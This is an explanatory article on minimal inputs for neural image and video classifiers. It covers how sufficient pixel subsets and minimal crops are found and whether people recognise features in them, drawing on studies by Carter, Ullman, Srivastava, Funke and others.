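# Whether the smallest inputs a neural network still classifies correctly contain features people recognise

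## What a minimal input is and how one is found

A minimal input is an image, or some other input, that has been cut down until removing one more piece would make it fail a condition fixed in advance. The usual condition is that a neural network gives the reduced image the same label as the whole one. Engineers make minimal inputs to find out which parts of a picture a network's decision depends on, and vision scientists make them to compare networks with people. For both purposes, it matters whether people recognise anything in what remains, such as a beak, a wheel or the loop of a 9. Sometimes they do, but in many published examples they see only scattered dots on a blank field, which the network still classifies with near certainty.

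The idea of a minimal input has roots in several fields. In 1999, Andreas Zeller published delta debugging, a way of shrinking inputs that crash a program. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still name. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, searched for the few pixels, words or DNA letters that are enough for a trained model to reach its decision. Most of the networks in this early work date from before 2021 and are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer networks. The definitions and search methods apply to newer networks equally well.

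### Probabilities, masks and crops

An image classifier takes a picture $x$ and returns a number $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the highest number is the prediction. Much of the work uses MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ten classes. A network with no information about the digit would give each class 0.1. The prediction can therefore stay the same even when the network becomes much less confident. If the probability of a 9 falls from 0.95 to 0.15, the prediction is still 9 as long as every other digit gets less than 0.15.

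A network built to take 784 pixel values cannot run on fewer, so experimenters usually mask pixels instead of deleting them. They keep a set of pixels $S$ at their original values and replace every other pixel with a fixed filler value; $x_S$ denotes the result. Carter and colleagues used each pixel's average value over the dataset. They also tried drawing the filler values at random from the data, which changed predictions by about the same amount, and they decided against zeros because zeros changed predictions more. Xu (2024), in *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, chose black for MNIST, reasoning that black carries no information when the digits are white strokes on a black background.

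That choice affects what a person will later see. With a black filling, masking a background pixel changes nothing, so the search can discard the whole background and leave only bits of stroke. With an average filling, a black pixel where digits usually have ink is also evidence and can end up in the minimal input, though few viewers would think of an absence of ink as a feature.

Cropping requires no filling. The experimenter cuts out a rectangle and enlarges it to the size required for the viewer or the network. However, the piece has to be one connected block, and its scale changes.

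### The condition that has to stay true

The reduction criterion is the condition that must hold at the end of the reduction. The loosest one in common use asks for the same top class:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x_S) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$$

A second criterion asks for confidence. With $k$ for the class that the network predicts on the full image and $t$ for a threshold, it reads:

$$f_k(x_S) \ge t$$

A minimal set of pixels that passes this test with everything else masked is called a sufficient input subset (SIS), a term Carter and colleagues introduced. They set $t$ at 0.7 for MNIST. Any threshold above 0.5 guarantees that $k$ is also the top class. Xu points out that if the prediction must stay correct in a ten-class problem, a threshold of 0.1 or less has no effect, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.1. Between those values, a class can pass the threshold while another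 class scores higher, so Xu also checks the label.

The third criterion looks inside the network. In the networks that Xu studied, each neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so for a given image every neuron is either on or off. The activation pattern $P(x)$ is the record of which are which, and the criterion is:

$$P(x_S) = P(x)$$

Xu again requires that the label also stay the same. The pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds, so the class probabilities can change while the pattern does not. Keeping the pattern fixed is still a far stricter condition than the other two, and in Xu's examples it leaves digits that are much easier to read.

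### Smallest, and merely irreducible

Suppose a classifier outputs "seven" whenever the image contains pixel *d*, or pixels *a*, *b* and *c* together. The set {*a*, *b*, *c*} is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one pixel changes the output. But {*d*} alone is also enough, so a 1-minimal input may be much larger than the smallest one that works.

Carter and colleagues would also like a subset that has no smaller passing set of any size inside it. A 1-minimal subset may not meet this standard, because pixels can count against a class. Suppose *a* passes alone, every pair from {*a*, *b*, *c*} fails, and all three together pass. The full set is then 1-minimal, even though it contains a single pixel that passes. Carter and colleagues prove only that their method returns a 1-minimal subset and that the search found no smaller passing set along the path it took.

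Nobody computes the true minimum for ordinary images. A 784-pixel image has $2^{784}$ subsets of pixels, a 237-digit number. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, define an explanation of a network's label as a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for that label when the rest are set to the background colour. They note that finding one exactly is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which no fast general method is known. Every study of realistic images therefore reports inputs found by a practical search, which may not be the smallest possible.

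### Backward selection

The method of Carter and colleagues starts from the full image and works down.

1. Mask one pixel, run the network, note the probability of the class, and put the pixel back. Do this for every pixel that remains.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss left the probability highest.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank, keeping a list of the order in which the pixels went.
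4. Go back up the list. Restore the pixel that went last, then the one before it, and so on, until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the sufficient input subset.

The search blanks out the whole image instead of stopping as soon as the probability drops below the threshold, because the probability can dip and then recover as more pixels are removed. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the dip leaves an overly large set of pixels, with a probability of 0.700. The full sweep finds a much smaller set, with a probability of 0.704, which they also judge more interpretable.

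The returned set is 1-minimal because of step 2. The search passed through this same set on the way down, then removed the pixel whose removal lowered the probability least. Even that took the probability below the threshold (otherwise step 4 would have stopped earlier), so removing any other pixel must do so too. For a simple model that adds up a weighted contribution from each pixel, the first set found is also the smallest possible, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

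The first round on a 28 by 28 image takes 784 runs of the network, the second takes 783, and so on down to one. Finding one subset for one digit therefore takes 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 runs. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the total is about 1.26 billion. Running each round's candidates in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, sped up the search by replacing the one-by-one trials with a gradient. One backward pass through the network estimates how much masking each pixel would change the probability. The search then masks a batch of the least important pixels and computes a new gradient. With batches of 100, the 224 by 224 photograph needs about 500 gradient passes. The final set always meets the threshold, but it may be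 larger than the one the exhaustive search would have found.

Sun and colleagues use a different method in their tool DeepCover. They make 2,000 copies of the image with random pixels masked, record whether the network still gives each copy the original label, and rank the pixels by how their presence or absence correlates with that result. Then they add pixels from the top of the ranking until the network gives the original label again. A pixel added early may become unnecessary after later ones are added, so the result need not be minimal. They expect the surplus to be small, and cite evidence that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. This matters for recognisability because the most thoroughly reduced input is unlikely to be the easiest to look at.

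### Delta debugging

Delta debugging can remove many pieces of an input at once. Its minimising version, ddmin, starts with an input that has some property (in software, that it crashes the program) and cuts it into two chunks. At each stage it tests every chunk on its own, then every complement, which is the input without one chunk. Whenever a smaller candidate keeps the property, the search continues from that candidate. If none does, ddmin doubles the number of chunks and tries again. It stops when each chunk is a single element and no removal succeeds. This order of tests follows the algorithm as Xu reproduces it. The online chapter *Delta Debugging* tests complements before chunks, which can change the final result.

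Suppose an input has eight pieces, A to H, and has the property only if it contains both C and F. The search first tests the halves, ABCD and EFGH, and each fails because it contains only one of the two. The search then splits the input into four pairs. No pair is enough alone, but the input keeps the property without AB, which leaves CDEFGH. The search next removes GH, leaving CDEF. Its halves, CD and EF, each fail, so the search tries single pieces and removes D, then E. Only C and F remain. Neither is enough alone, so the search stops.

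For an input of $n$ elements, the number of tests grows with $n^2$ in the worst case, but it is usually far lower because one successful test can remove a quarter or half of the input. The result is 1-minimal. The search works with any property that a program can check, so Xu could run a version adapted to images under all three reduction criteria. The result depends on what the check accepts. The same chapter gives the example of a compiler crash. If the test accepts any compiler error, the search may shrink the program to a plain syntax error unrelated to the original bug. The same objection applies to an image that a network still labels "5" with a probability barely above chance.

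### Searching through crops

The third search works down a tree of image patches, and in its original form people classify the patches. Ullman and colleagues began with ten greyscale images, each showing an object of a different class. They made five slightly reduced versions of each image, by cropping it or lowering its resolution, and showed them to new viewers. If at least half of the viewers recognised a version, the researchers made five reduced versions of that one and showed them to more new viewers. A patch is a minimal recognisable configuration, or MIRC, if at least half of its viewers recognise it but fewer than half recognise each of its five reduced versions.

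This is the crop counterpart of 1-minimality and has the same limits. It considers only the five possible next reductions, and the experimenter chooses their size. Testing people takes many viewers, because someone who has seen a larger piece of a picture will recognise a smaller one from memory. Each viewer therefore saw only one patch from each image and took part only once, so the study needed about 14,000 viewers for 3,553 patches.

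The search also gives the recognition gap, which is the drop in recognition rate between the smallest recognisable crop and the next, slightly smaller one. In the worked example in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 90 per cent of viewers recognise the first crop and 20 per cent recognise the second, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A large gap means that a small cut removed something that recognition depended on.

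Minimal inputs can also be found using a network instead of human viewers. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks' answers on regions that differ by as little as one row or column of pixels. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* includes a search for the smallest patches that its models still recognise correctly. When a network is used, the criterion is again a class or a probability, and whether people can recognise the resulting crop is a separate question.

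### What the first sufficient subsets looked like

In 2018 Carter and colleagues tried backward selection on text, DNA and digits, and much of what remained was readable. The subsets from beer reviews that a model had marked as praising the aroma included "creme brulee" and "grapefruit mango pineapple". For 422 networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA, the subsets were closer to known binding patterns than those from competing methods. On MNIST, the subsets for the digit 4 fell into groups, including one with a pair of parallel slanted lines that, according to Carter and colleagues, never occurs in other digits.

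Carter and colleagues also used the beer reviews to test whether the sentences people pick out are enough for the model. When they fed it only the sentences that human readers had marked as carrying the opinion about aroma, it often failed to reach its original prediction. So the part people consider relevant may be too little for the model, even where the model's own minimal input consists of meaningful words. Text has an advantage over images here, since a single word, unlike a single pixel, means something to a reader.

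### Four meanings of "recognisable"

Studies of minimal inputs measure recognisability in at least four ways, and a result under one can look quite different under another.

The most direct test is to have people name the class. Ullman and colleagues did this with crops, and Carter, Jain and colleagues with masked photographs, which four participants had to sort into ten classes. The answer format affects how to read the scores, because someone guessing from a list of ten gets 10 per cent right, while someone guessing without a list gets almost none.

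A stricter test is to have people point out parts, such as a wing or a handle. A viewer may say "boat" because of a patch of water with no boat in it, or find an eye without knowing what animal it belongs to. Ullman and colleagues suspect that naming an object and identifying its parts are separate stages in human vision, and that people first make a rough guess at the class, which then triggers a detailed interpretation of the parts.

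Other studies use no viewers and instead measure how much the kept region overlaps with an object already marked in the image, as Sun and colleagues do in one of their evaluations. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures where the region is, not whether people can recognise what it shows. Fifty scattered pixels inside a dog's outline all count as on the object, even though no one could recognise a dog from them. A patch of sky scores zero even if it makes a viewer think of aeroplanes.

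Lastly, authors judge their own pictures by eye, as Xu does when saying which reduced digits remain readable. These judgements are less reliable because the author knows the right answer and has the original alongside. A few dots in an arc look like the bottom of a 0 to someone who has just seen the 0. Such judgements can be trusted for large differences, such as between a nearly whole digit and three dots, but much less for anything in between.

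### Why one image has many minimal inputs

All of these measures apply to one minimal input, but an image usually has several, mainly because its evidence is redundant. If a network responds separately to a car's wheels and its windscreen, either is enough for it to classify the image. Carter and colleagues analyse two extreme cases. If the score equals the strongest of several separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone, their search returns each piece as its own subset. If the score equals the weakest, so that all the pieces must be present, the search returns one subset containing all of them. Real inputs fall between these extremes. The DNA sequences mostly had one sufficient subset each, while one of the beer reviews had three that shared no word positions.

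To find more subsets, the method masks the first one and searches the rest of the image, repeating this until what remains no longer reaches the threshold. If the filling alone reaches the threshold, there is nothing to explain and the method returns no subset. The method can miss some sufficient subsets because the ones it returns cannot share pixels. For example, if {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} are both sufficient, finding the first masks *b*, so the method cannot find the second.

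The search procedure also affects which pixels are kept. When removing any of several pixels would lower the network's confidence by the same small amount, an arbitrary rule has to decide which goes first. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that such a rule made kept pixels build up along the bottom border in one network. The result also depends on the threshold, the filling and the network. On MNIST, the subsets that were enough for one of two equally accurate networks were typically not enough for the other. One network relied mostly on short connected strokes, and the other on pixels spread over the whole digit.

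An unrecognisable minimal input is therefore good evidence that those pixels are enough for that network when the removed pixels are filled in that way. It does little to show that the network ignores the beak or the wheel, because another minimal subset may well contain that feature.

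## The smallest regions people can recognise, and how networks do on them

Ullman and colleagues used people's responses to decide how far an image could shrink, so the remaining crops are recognisable by design. Running a network on the same crops shows whether its answers depend on the same details. Each step cut the crop's size or resolution by about a fifth, and viewers had unlimited time. The 50 per cent cut-off for recognition is arbitrary, but according to the Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*, the results don't depend much on it.

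The crops at the end of the search are so small that the eye in a MIRC of a horse's head may be only one or two pixels.

Just below that size, people's recognition drops sharply. The average drop, called the recognition gap, was 0.71 ± 0.05 for people and 0.14 ± 0.24 for machine vision algorithms on the same crops, as quoted in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. The algorithms' gaps also varied much more. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models of the time lacked.

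### What a gap on human-selected crops can show

Part of the difference comes from how the experiment picks its crops. A MIRC has to pass the 50 per cent mark and its reduced versions have to fall short of it, so the human gap must be positive. The procedure doesn't require a network to have a gap at the same place.

The size of the human gap also depends on which reduced version the crop is compared with. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that Ullman and colleagues used the one people recognised least often. Suppose 90 per cent of viewers recognise a crop, and 45, 40, 35, 30 and 20 per cent recognise its five reduced versions. The gap is 0.7 if the crop is compared with the least recognised version, but 0.45 if it is compared with the most recognised.

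A small gap between the network's recognition of the MIRC and of the reduced crop is also ambiguous. The network may still recognise the reduced crop, or it may have already failed on the MIRC, having lost the object at some larger size. Its recognition could drop sharply at different crops, so the same critics want machines tested on crops that machines selected. They also object to the word "critical", because networks classify ordinary photographs very well, so any features they lack can't be necessary for that task, even if human recognition depends on them.

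The 2016 result shows that the algorithms' answers did not depend on the same small details as people's. But every crop in the experiment was chosen based on what human viewers could recognise. The experiment therefore did not test the smallest inputs a network still classifies correctly, or whether people would recognise anything in them.

### The parts people can name

Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, studied what people see in minimal crops. Online viewers consistently identified about eight elements in each one, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. When a further cut made the object unrecognisable, viewers could no longer interpret its parts either. Naming the class and pointing out parts are different tests of recognisability, but people start to fail both at about the same point.

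That doesn't show whether people recognise the object from its parts or the parts from the object. Someone who has decided that a patch shows a horse may call any dark dot in the right place an eye. If so, people would stop identifying the parts simply because they no longer recognised the object.

To test whether particular details matter, Ben-Yosef and colleagues altered the minimal crops and showed them to viewers. In some tests they recoloured up to four pixels to match their neighbours, which was enough to remove the dark spot that marks a horse's eye. In others they redrew the crop as a sketch and changed one property of its lines, such as the straightness of a bicycle's tubes. Recognition fell significantly for many of the properties they tested. This is better evidence than the joint failure, because the experimenters chose the detail in advance and left most of the picture unchanged.

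They had found these details by comparing each minimal crop with its unrecognisable version. In one pair, the reduced crop was missing a piece of contour. In another, two contours no longer met at a sharp bend. The researchers then checked whether losing the same property went with a drop in recognition in other pairs, and whether adding it to a computer model helped the model locate parts.

The model starts from a patch and a proposed category, for example "horse's head", so it doesn't have to work out what the object is. It searches the patch for three kinds of element:

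- points, such as an eye
- contours, such as the border of a tie
- square regions, which it describes by their texture and general appearance

It then searches for the arrangement of these elements that best fits what it learned from examples marked up by people. For each type of crop, the researchers trained it on 120 positive and 25,000 negative examples, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

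A basic version of the model used only the positions of the elements relative to one another and to the patch, and the visual appearance along contours and inside regions. The full version had 14 types of property and relation. Some describe a single element, such as how strongly a point stands out as a local light or dark spot, or how far a contour departs from a straight line or a circular arc. Others describe a pair of elements, such as whether two contours run parallel, continue smoothly into each other or have a gap that an edge could bridge, whether a point lies inside a region, or whether a contour ends in a region.

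Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested both versions on new crops of a horse's head, a man in a suit, an eye and a bicycle. The score was the area marked by both the model and a person, divided by the total area either had marked, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The basic version averaged 0.48 and the full version 0.62, while two people marking the same crop agreed at 0.78. The extra relations therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the basic version and human agreement. The list, or the way the model uses it, is still incomplete, but the features in the smallest crops people can recognise are largely ones a person could describe, such as a straight tube, a dark spot or two edges that meet.

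### Minimal videos

Motion can make up for some of the missing detail. In *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) used short clips of people doing things with objects, such as rowing, mopping or playing the violin. They took a region of 50 by 50 pixels from two to five frames of each clip and looped it at two frames a second. They then reduced the region by cropping it, lowering its resolution or removing a frame. Thirty viewers described each version in their own words, and a version counted as recognised if more than half of them got both the object and the action right. A minimal video is a version that viewers recognise but that becomes unrecognisable, by the same measure, after any one of these reductions.

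The average minimal video had two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels, or about 800 pixels in total. The original clips averaged 175 frames of 320 by 240 pixels, or about 13.4 million pixels, roughly 17,000 times as many. Viewers recognised 71 per cent of the minimal videos on average, compared with 94 per cent of the full clips.

Removing one of the two frames left a still image that showed almost everything visible before, but recognition dropped to 16 per cent. A small spatial reduction preserved nearly all of the motion, but recognition dropped to 29 per cent. Viewers evidently needed both the shapes and their motion.

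As with the still crops, people who recognised a minimal video could also name what was in it. Ben-Yosef and colleagues asked viewers to label 31 components across five types of minimal video, and on average 77 per cent labelled a given component correctly. In the mopping video, most could identify the arm, the legs, the stick and the vacuum cleaner. Viewers consistently struggled to identify these components in the reduced versions.

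The researchers first tested networks trained on full-length clips. The networks' accuracy fell substantially on minimal videos. In one typical case, 75 per cent of people named the action, but the correct answer was not among the network's top ten predictions. This is not very surprising, because the networks had never trained on anything so small.

For a fairer test, Ben-Yosef and colleagues took a network trained on a large collection of sports videos and fine-tuned it to separate minimal rowing videos from all others, using 25 rowing examples and 10,000 negatives. It reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it ranked every rowing video above every non-rowing video. They then collected 30 videos that the network had wrongly accepted as rowing. The network had scored these above most of the real rowing videos, but people mistook none of them for rowing. Choosing the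 network's mistakes biases this comparison in people's favour, but it also revealed errors that people don't seem to make.

The researchers tested the recognition gap on 20 minimal rowing videos, 20 spatially reduced versions and 20 versions with a frame removed. Spatial reduction lowered human recognition by 0.63 on average, and removing a frame lowered it by 0.68. The network's scores changed significantly less, though the researchers give no figure. Adding artificially varied training examples, a standard way to enlarge a small training set, did not make the network's results match people's.

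The researchers chose these rowing videos because the human gap was large. The average recognition rates in their wider set of 20 minimal videos imply gaps of 0.42 and 0.55, which are still big drops, but the rowing figures are near the top of the range for people. Nobody looked for reductions that would lower the network's recognition as much. The network also had only 25 positive examples to learn from, which may have been too few for it to learn the details that people use.

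### A newer network on kitchen videos

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Machine Minds*, applied the method to videos from cameras people wore while working in their kitchens. Their dataset, Epic-ReduAct, contains reduced versions of 36 clips, each about two seconds long. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, extended it to 8,151 videos and collected answers from 4,360 people.

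The network in the 2026 study was Side4Video, which adds a small trainable video component to an image encoder already trained on pictures and captions. The researchers trained it on 67,179 kitchen clips, leaving out the 36 test clips. It takes eight frames of each clip, at 224 by 224 pixels, and outputs a verb such as "put" or "wash". People typed up to three words for the action and the object, and a program scored how close their meaning was to the reference answer. The two tasks are not quite equal, because only people had to name the object.

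To find the minimal clips, the researchers cropped each video towards its four corners, then did the same to every crop that at least half of the viewers recognised, for up to seven rounds. To limit the number of tests, they assumed that if people could not recognise a crop, they would not recognise any smaller crop within it. This seems reasonable for people, because in a pilot experiment they rarely recognised a crop inside one they had failed on. But the network went from a wrong answer to a right one in 257 of the steps from a larger crop to a smaller one, so the assumption does not hold for it.

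Cropping a minimal clip lowered human recognition by 0.373 on average. The network's average change was close to zero, but its direction is unclear. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues report an average gap of −0.037, meaning that cropping slightly raised the network's confidence, and describe the gaps as mostly negative. Yet their breakdown by verb shows a gain for only two of the fourteen verbs and a loss for eleven. The larger gain is 0.023, so no weighting of the verbs could produce an average gain of 0.037. Either the two calculations cover different sets of clips or one of them has the wrong sign.

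A near-zero gap is also hard to interpret here. For each verb, the researchers set a confidence threshold so that the share of the network's answers passing it matched the human recognition rate on minimal clips. For "put", the human rate was 59 per cent, and they give 0.15 as an example of the matching threshold. They then measured how much the network's confidence fell on the clips above the threshold. This equalises the pass rates, but a network that gives the right verb a confidence of 0.15 has hardly recognised the action, and its confidence can fall by at most 0.15.

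The choice of clips makes this more likely. Half of the 36 were "hard", meaning that another network of similar accuracy had failed to put the right answer among its top five. For "peel" and "serve", Side4Video's confidence barely changed on any clip, probably because it was almost zero to begin with. Where the network lost noticeable confidence, people still lost more (0.39 against 0.15 for "take", and 0.31 against 0.19 for "turn on"). So the difference between people and the network is probably real, but the averages understate how much cropping affects the network.

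The researchers also cut each minimal clip into five time blocks and played them out of order. This kept every frame and the motion within each block. People's recognition fell by 0.247 on average, less than it did after cropping, but 345 of the 474 scrambled clips still dropped below the 50 per cent line. People recognised the other 129, while the network classified 48 of the 474 correctly.

When clips were scrambled, the network's confidence rose in 60 per cent of those showing washing, cutting or peeling, which look much the same from one moment to the next. It rose in 26 per cent of those showing actions with a clearer order, such as opening or pouring. The figures for people were 12 and 5 per cent.

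To find out what people and the network were relying on, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues outlined the hand doing the action, the object it was handling and the other objects in view, then measured how much of each remained in every crop. When people stopped recognising an action, the crop had removed an average of 24 percentage points of the handled object's original area. The loss was 14 points both when the network failed and when it succeeded, so losing the handled object doesn't explain the network's failures. Losing the other objects may explain them better, since crops on which the network failed had lost about 10 points of those objects' area, compared with 6 points for crops on which it recovered the right answer.

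Those averages are close together, and a crop usually removes several things at once, so individual clips show the pattern more clearly. In one clip, the correct verb was "put". When a crop removed 96 per cent of the surrounding objects but kept most of the hand and the handled object, the network classified the action as "close", although people could still identify it. When a different crop kept 79 per cent of the surroundings, 3 per cent of the handled object and less than 1 per cent of the hand, the network classified the action correctly. It might have output "put" only because that is a common kitchen verb, but the crop showed little of the action.

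Context helps people too. In *Primed for Action*, a conference abstract on the same kind of video, viewers who saw a frame from the original, uncropped video before the minimal clip recognised 78 per cent of the actions, compared with 57 per cent when the frame was scrambled to remove its layout. So the hand and the object matter most to people when a tight crop has removed the kitchen, and the crops alone may understate how much people normally use the rest of the scene. The abstract also reports that viewers' eyes followed the handled object more closely than the hand.

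The 2026 comparison tests only one network, Side4Video, which dates from 2023. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues leave models that combine video with language to future work, so their results don't show whether newer systems also rely on surroundings or whether this is particular to Side4Video's design and its training on kitchen videos.

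## The smallest crops networks can classify, and what people see in them

A search for the smallest crops that a network can classify has to follow the network's answers instead of people's. It can also be far more thorough, because one network can process thousands of crops of the same picture. Srivastava and colleagues tested every possible square region, at several sizes, in 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. They did this for VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, three convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. One photograph took about five minutes on eight graphics processors.

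### Regions where a two-pixel cut changes the answer

Srivastava and colleagues enlarge each region to the network's input size and count a classification as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They then compare the region with versions moved by one pixel or cropped so that the side is two pixels shorter. They call the region a fragile recognition image if such a change makes a correct classification wrong or a wrong one correct. Their loose definition requires at least one of the possible changes to do this, and their strict definition requires all of them to.

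The closest match to a human minimal crop is a region that the network classifies correctly but gets wrong after every two-pixel cut. These cuts are much smaller than those of Ullman and colleagues. In a photograph 375 pixels high, a region a fifth as high is 75 pixels across, so two pixels are less than 3 per cent of that.

Under the loose definition, almost 2 per cent of regions with sides four-fifths the length of the photograph's shorter side were fragile for ResNet. Smaller regions were fragile more often. The paper gives a rate of almost 8 per cent for regions with sides one-fifth that length, which is a fourfold increase, but it also describes the increase as eightfold. Under the strict definition, about 0.4 per cent of these smaller regions were fragile.

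Only about half of these are minimal inputs in the usual sense, where the cut turned a right answer wrong. In the other half, the network classified the region correctly only after the cut. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also found that cropping kitchen videos turned some wrong answers right.

Networks were already known to be sensitive to position. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), a fixed one-pixel shift changed the networks' answers 30 per cent of the time. Srivastava and colleagues checked whether fragile regions were another case of this sensitivity. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and widened its pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response within an area. When they moved a 12-pixel picture across a black background, one-pixel moves changed the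 label 75 per cent of the time with the original pooling and 10 per cent with the wide pooling. With crops of the same size, about 65 per cent of regions were still fragile under wide pooling. Unlike moving an object, moving a crop drops a column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the other, and the label evidently depended on pixels at the border.

More recent networks are less fragile, but small changes can still alter their labels. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a 224-pixel crop by one pixel within a 256-pixel photograph. At least one such move changed the label for about 14 per cent of images with ResNet-50 and about 7 per cent with DINOv2, a much newer network trained without labels on a very large collection of images. These crops contained the whole object, so they were far from minimal.

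Shifman and Weiss also found a way to make labels more stable without changing the network. A fixed formula scores every slightly smaller crop of the picture, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring crop. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of changed labels to about 1 per cent, even when the formula was a random filter, and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. A system can therefore become much more stable when pictures are cropped slightly, without its features becoming any more recognisable.

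### What people made of the fragile regions

Srivastava and colleagues drew 40 fragile regions at random and paired each with its slightly cut version. They showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 online workers, who chose one of ten labels, such as "dog", "boat" or "furniture". The share of correct answers differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the two versions, while the networks' confidence in the true class differed by 56 points.

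If the human figure of 14.5 points is the average size of the difference regardless of direction, chance could account for most of it. Two groups of 20 people would differ by about 13 points on average without any real effect if each person had a 50% chance of being right.

The tasks were also unequal. People chose from ten broad labels, while the networks chose from 1,000 narrow ones, though with five attempts. Someone who notices fur can answer "dog" for both crops, even if the cut has removed the details that distinguish breeds.

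Srivastava and colleagues report the difference in success but not the success rates themselves, so people may have recognised both versions or neither. The test shows that a two-pixel cut affects people much less than it affects the networks, but it doesn't show how often people recognise what the networks classify.

The location of the regions gives some indication of whether they contain features people recognise. On six of the pictures used by Ullman and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues compared human minimal crops with the network's strictly fragile regions of about the same size. They found 5.3 human minimal crops and 13.4 fragile regions per picture. The human crops centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while the network's regions contained mostly background. The two sets overlapped by less than 6 per cent in every picture.

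The counts are hard to compare because the network search tried every position, while the human search followed only a few crops at each step. The overlap figure is also weak evidence if the maps mark only the position of each region, as the fragility maps elsewhere in the paper do. Two almost identical crops one pixel apart would then show no overlap. The description "mostly background" covers only six pictures. Across ImageNet, Srivastava and colleagues found that fragile regions usually lay within the object, and that the small ones were often near its edge.

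### Repeating the human experiment with a network

The exhaustive search differs from the human experiment in step size and rules. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Christina Funke and colleagues followed the human procedure more closely. They started with a 224-pixel picture and the network BagNet-33. At each step they reduced the picture by 20 per cent, by cropping towards a corner or lowering the resolution, and kept the version with the highest predicted probability for the true class. They stopped when every further reduction brought that probability below 0.5.

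The average recognition gap on the pictures from the human study was 0.99 ± 0.01. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The gap was also large for a sample of ImageNet photographs. Both gaps are far larger than the small one that Ullman and colleagues had measured for algorithms on crops chosen using people's responses.

Funke and colleagues conclude that a network can be just as sensitive as people to small reductions, and that only the precise features in the minimal crops differ. They also argue that a network's failure on human minimal crops doesn't show that it lacks features critical for recognition. If it did, people's poor performance on crops selected by a network would show that people lack them too, which nobody would accept.

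The symmetry argument holds whatever the exact size of the gap. The 0.99 should be compared with the human figure with care, because it is one network's probability, while the human figure is a share of viewers. Suppose ten people look at smaller and smaller crops, and each goes from full recognition to none in one step, but at a different size. The share who recognise the object then falls gradually. One network corresponds to one of those viewers, so the share of many different networks that give the right class would be a closer counterpart to the human figure.

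Funke and colleagues point out that networks also tend to be overconfident, giving nearly all their probability to one class. When the top class changes, the probability of the original top class can therefore fall from almost 1 to almost 0. So the figure of 0.99 doesn't show that the network is more sensitive than people.

The rules for averaging have the opposite effect. Funke and colleagues compared each minimal crop with its best-recognised reduced version, which makes their gap as small as possible. According to a personal communication quoted in the paper, Ullman and colleagues averaged only over minimal crops that more than 65 per cent of people recognised and reduced crops that fewer than 20 per cent did, so the human average could not include any gap below 0.45.

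Another weakness is that the average of 0.99 comes from only three pictures. Nine of the ten original pictures matched an ImageNet class, and BagNet-33 gave the right class a probability of at least 0.5 on three of those nine. In the ImageNet sample, about 60 per cent of photographs reached that threshold.

BagNet-33 is also an unusual network. Funke and colleagues chose this version of ResNet-50 because it can process very small pictures, but it can draw only on patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It can't relate parts that lie further apart, so it has no access to an object's overall shape, and the search may simply shrink the crop to a single patch that holds nearly all of the network's strongest local evidence. In another experiment in the same paper, on a task about open and closed outlines, BagNet-33 failed on a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 classified well. The two networks had learned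 different strategies, so findings from one may not apply to the other.

### A network trained to classify from one patch

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) provide a second test of the argument, using networks trained for small crops. They trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes on greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, most of them from CIFAR-10. Each network cuts the picture into overlapping patches, enlarges every patch to 32 by 32 pixels and scores it for all ten classes. The highest score from any patch decides the label. The network therefore learns both to find the most informative patch and to classify it.

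The network reached 50 per cent accuracy on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14 per cent of the picture, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. As the patches shrank, its confidence usually collapsed at one size. The largest single drop averaged 0.62, whereas an even decline from 1 to 0.1 over the 15 steps from the full picture to a 2 by 2 patch would be 0.06 per step.

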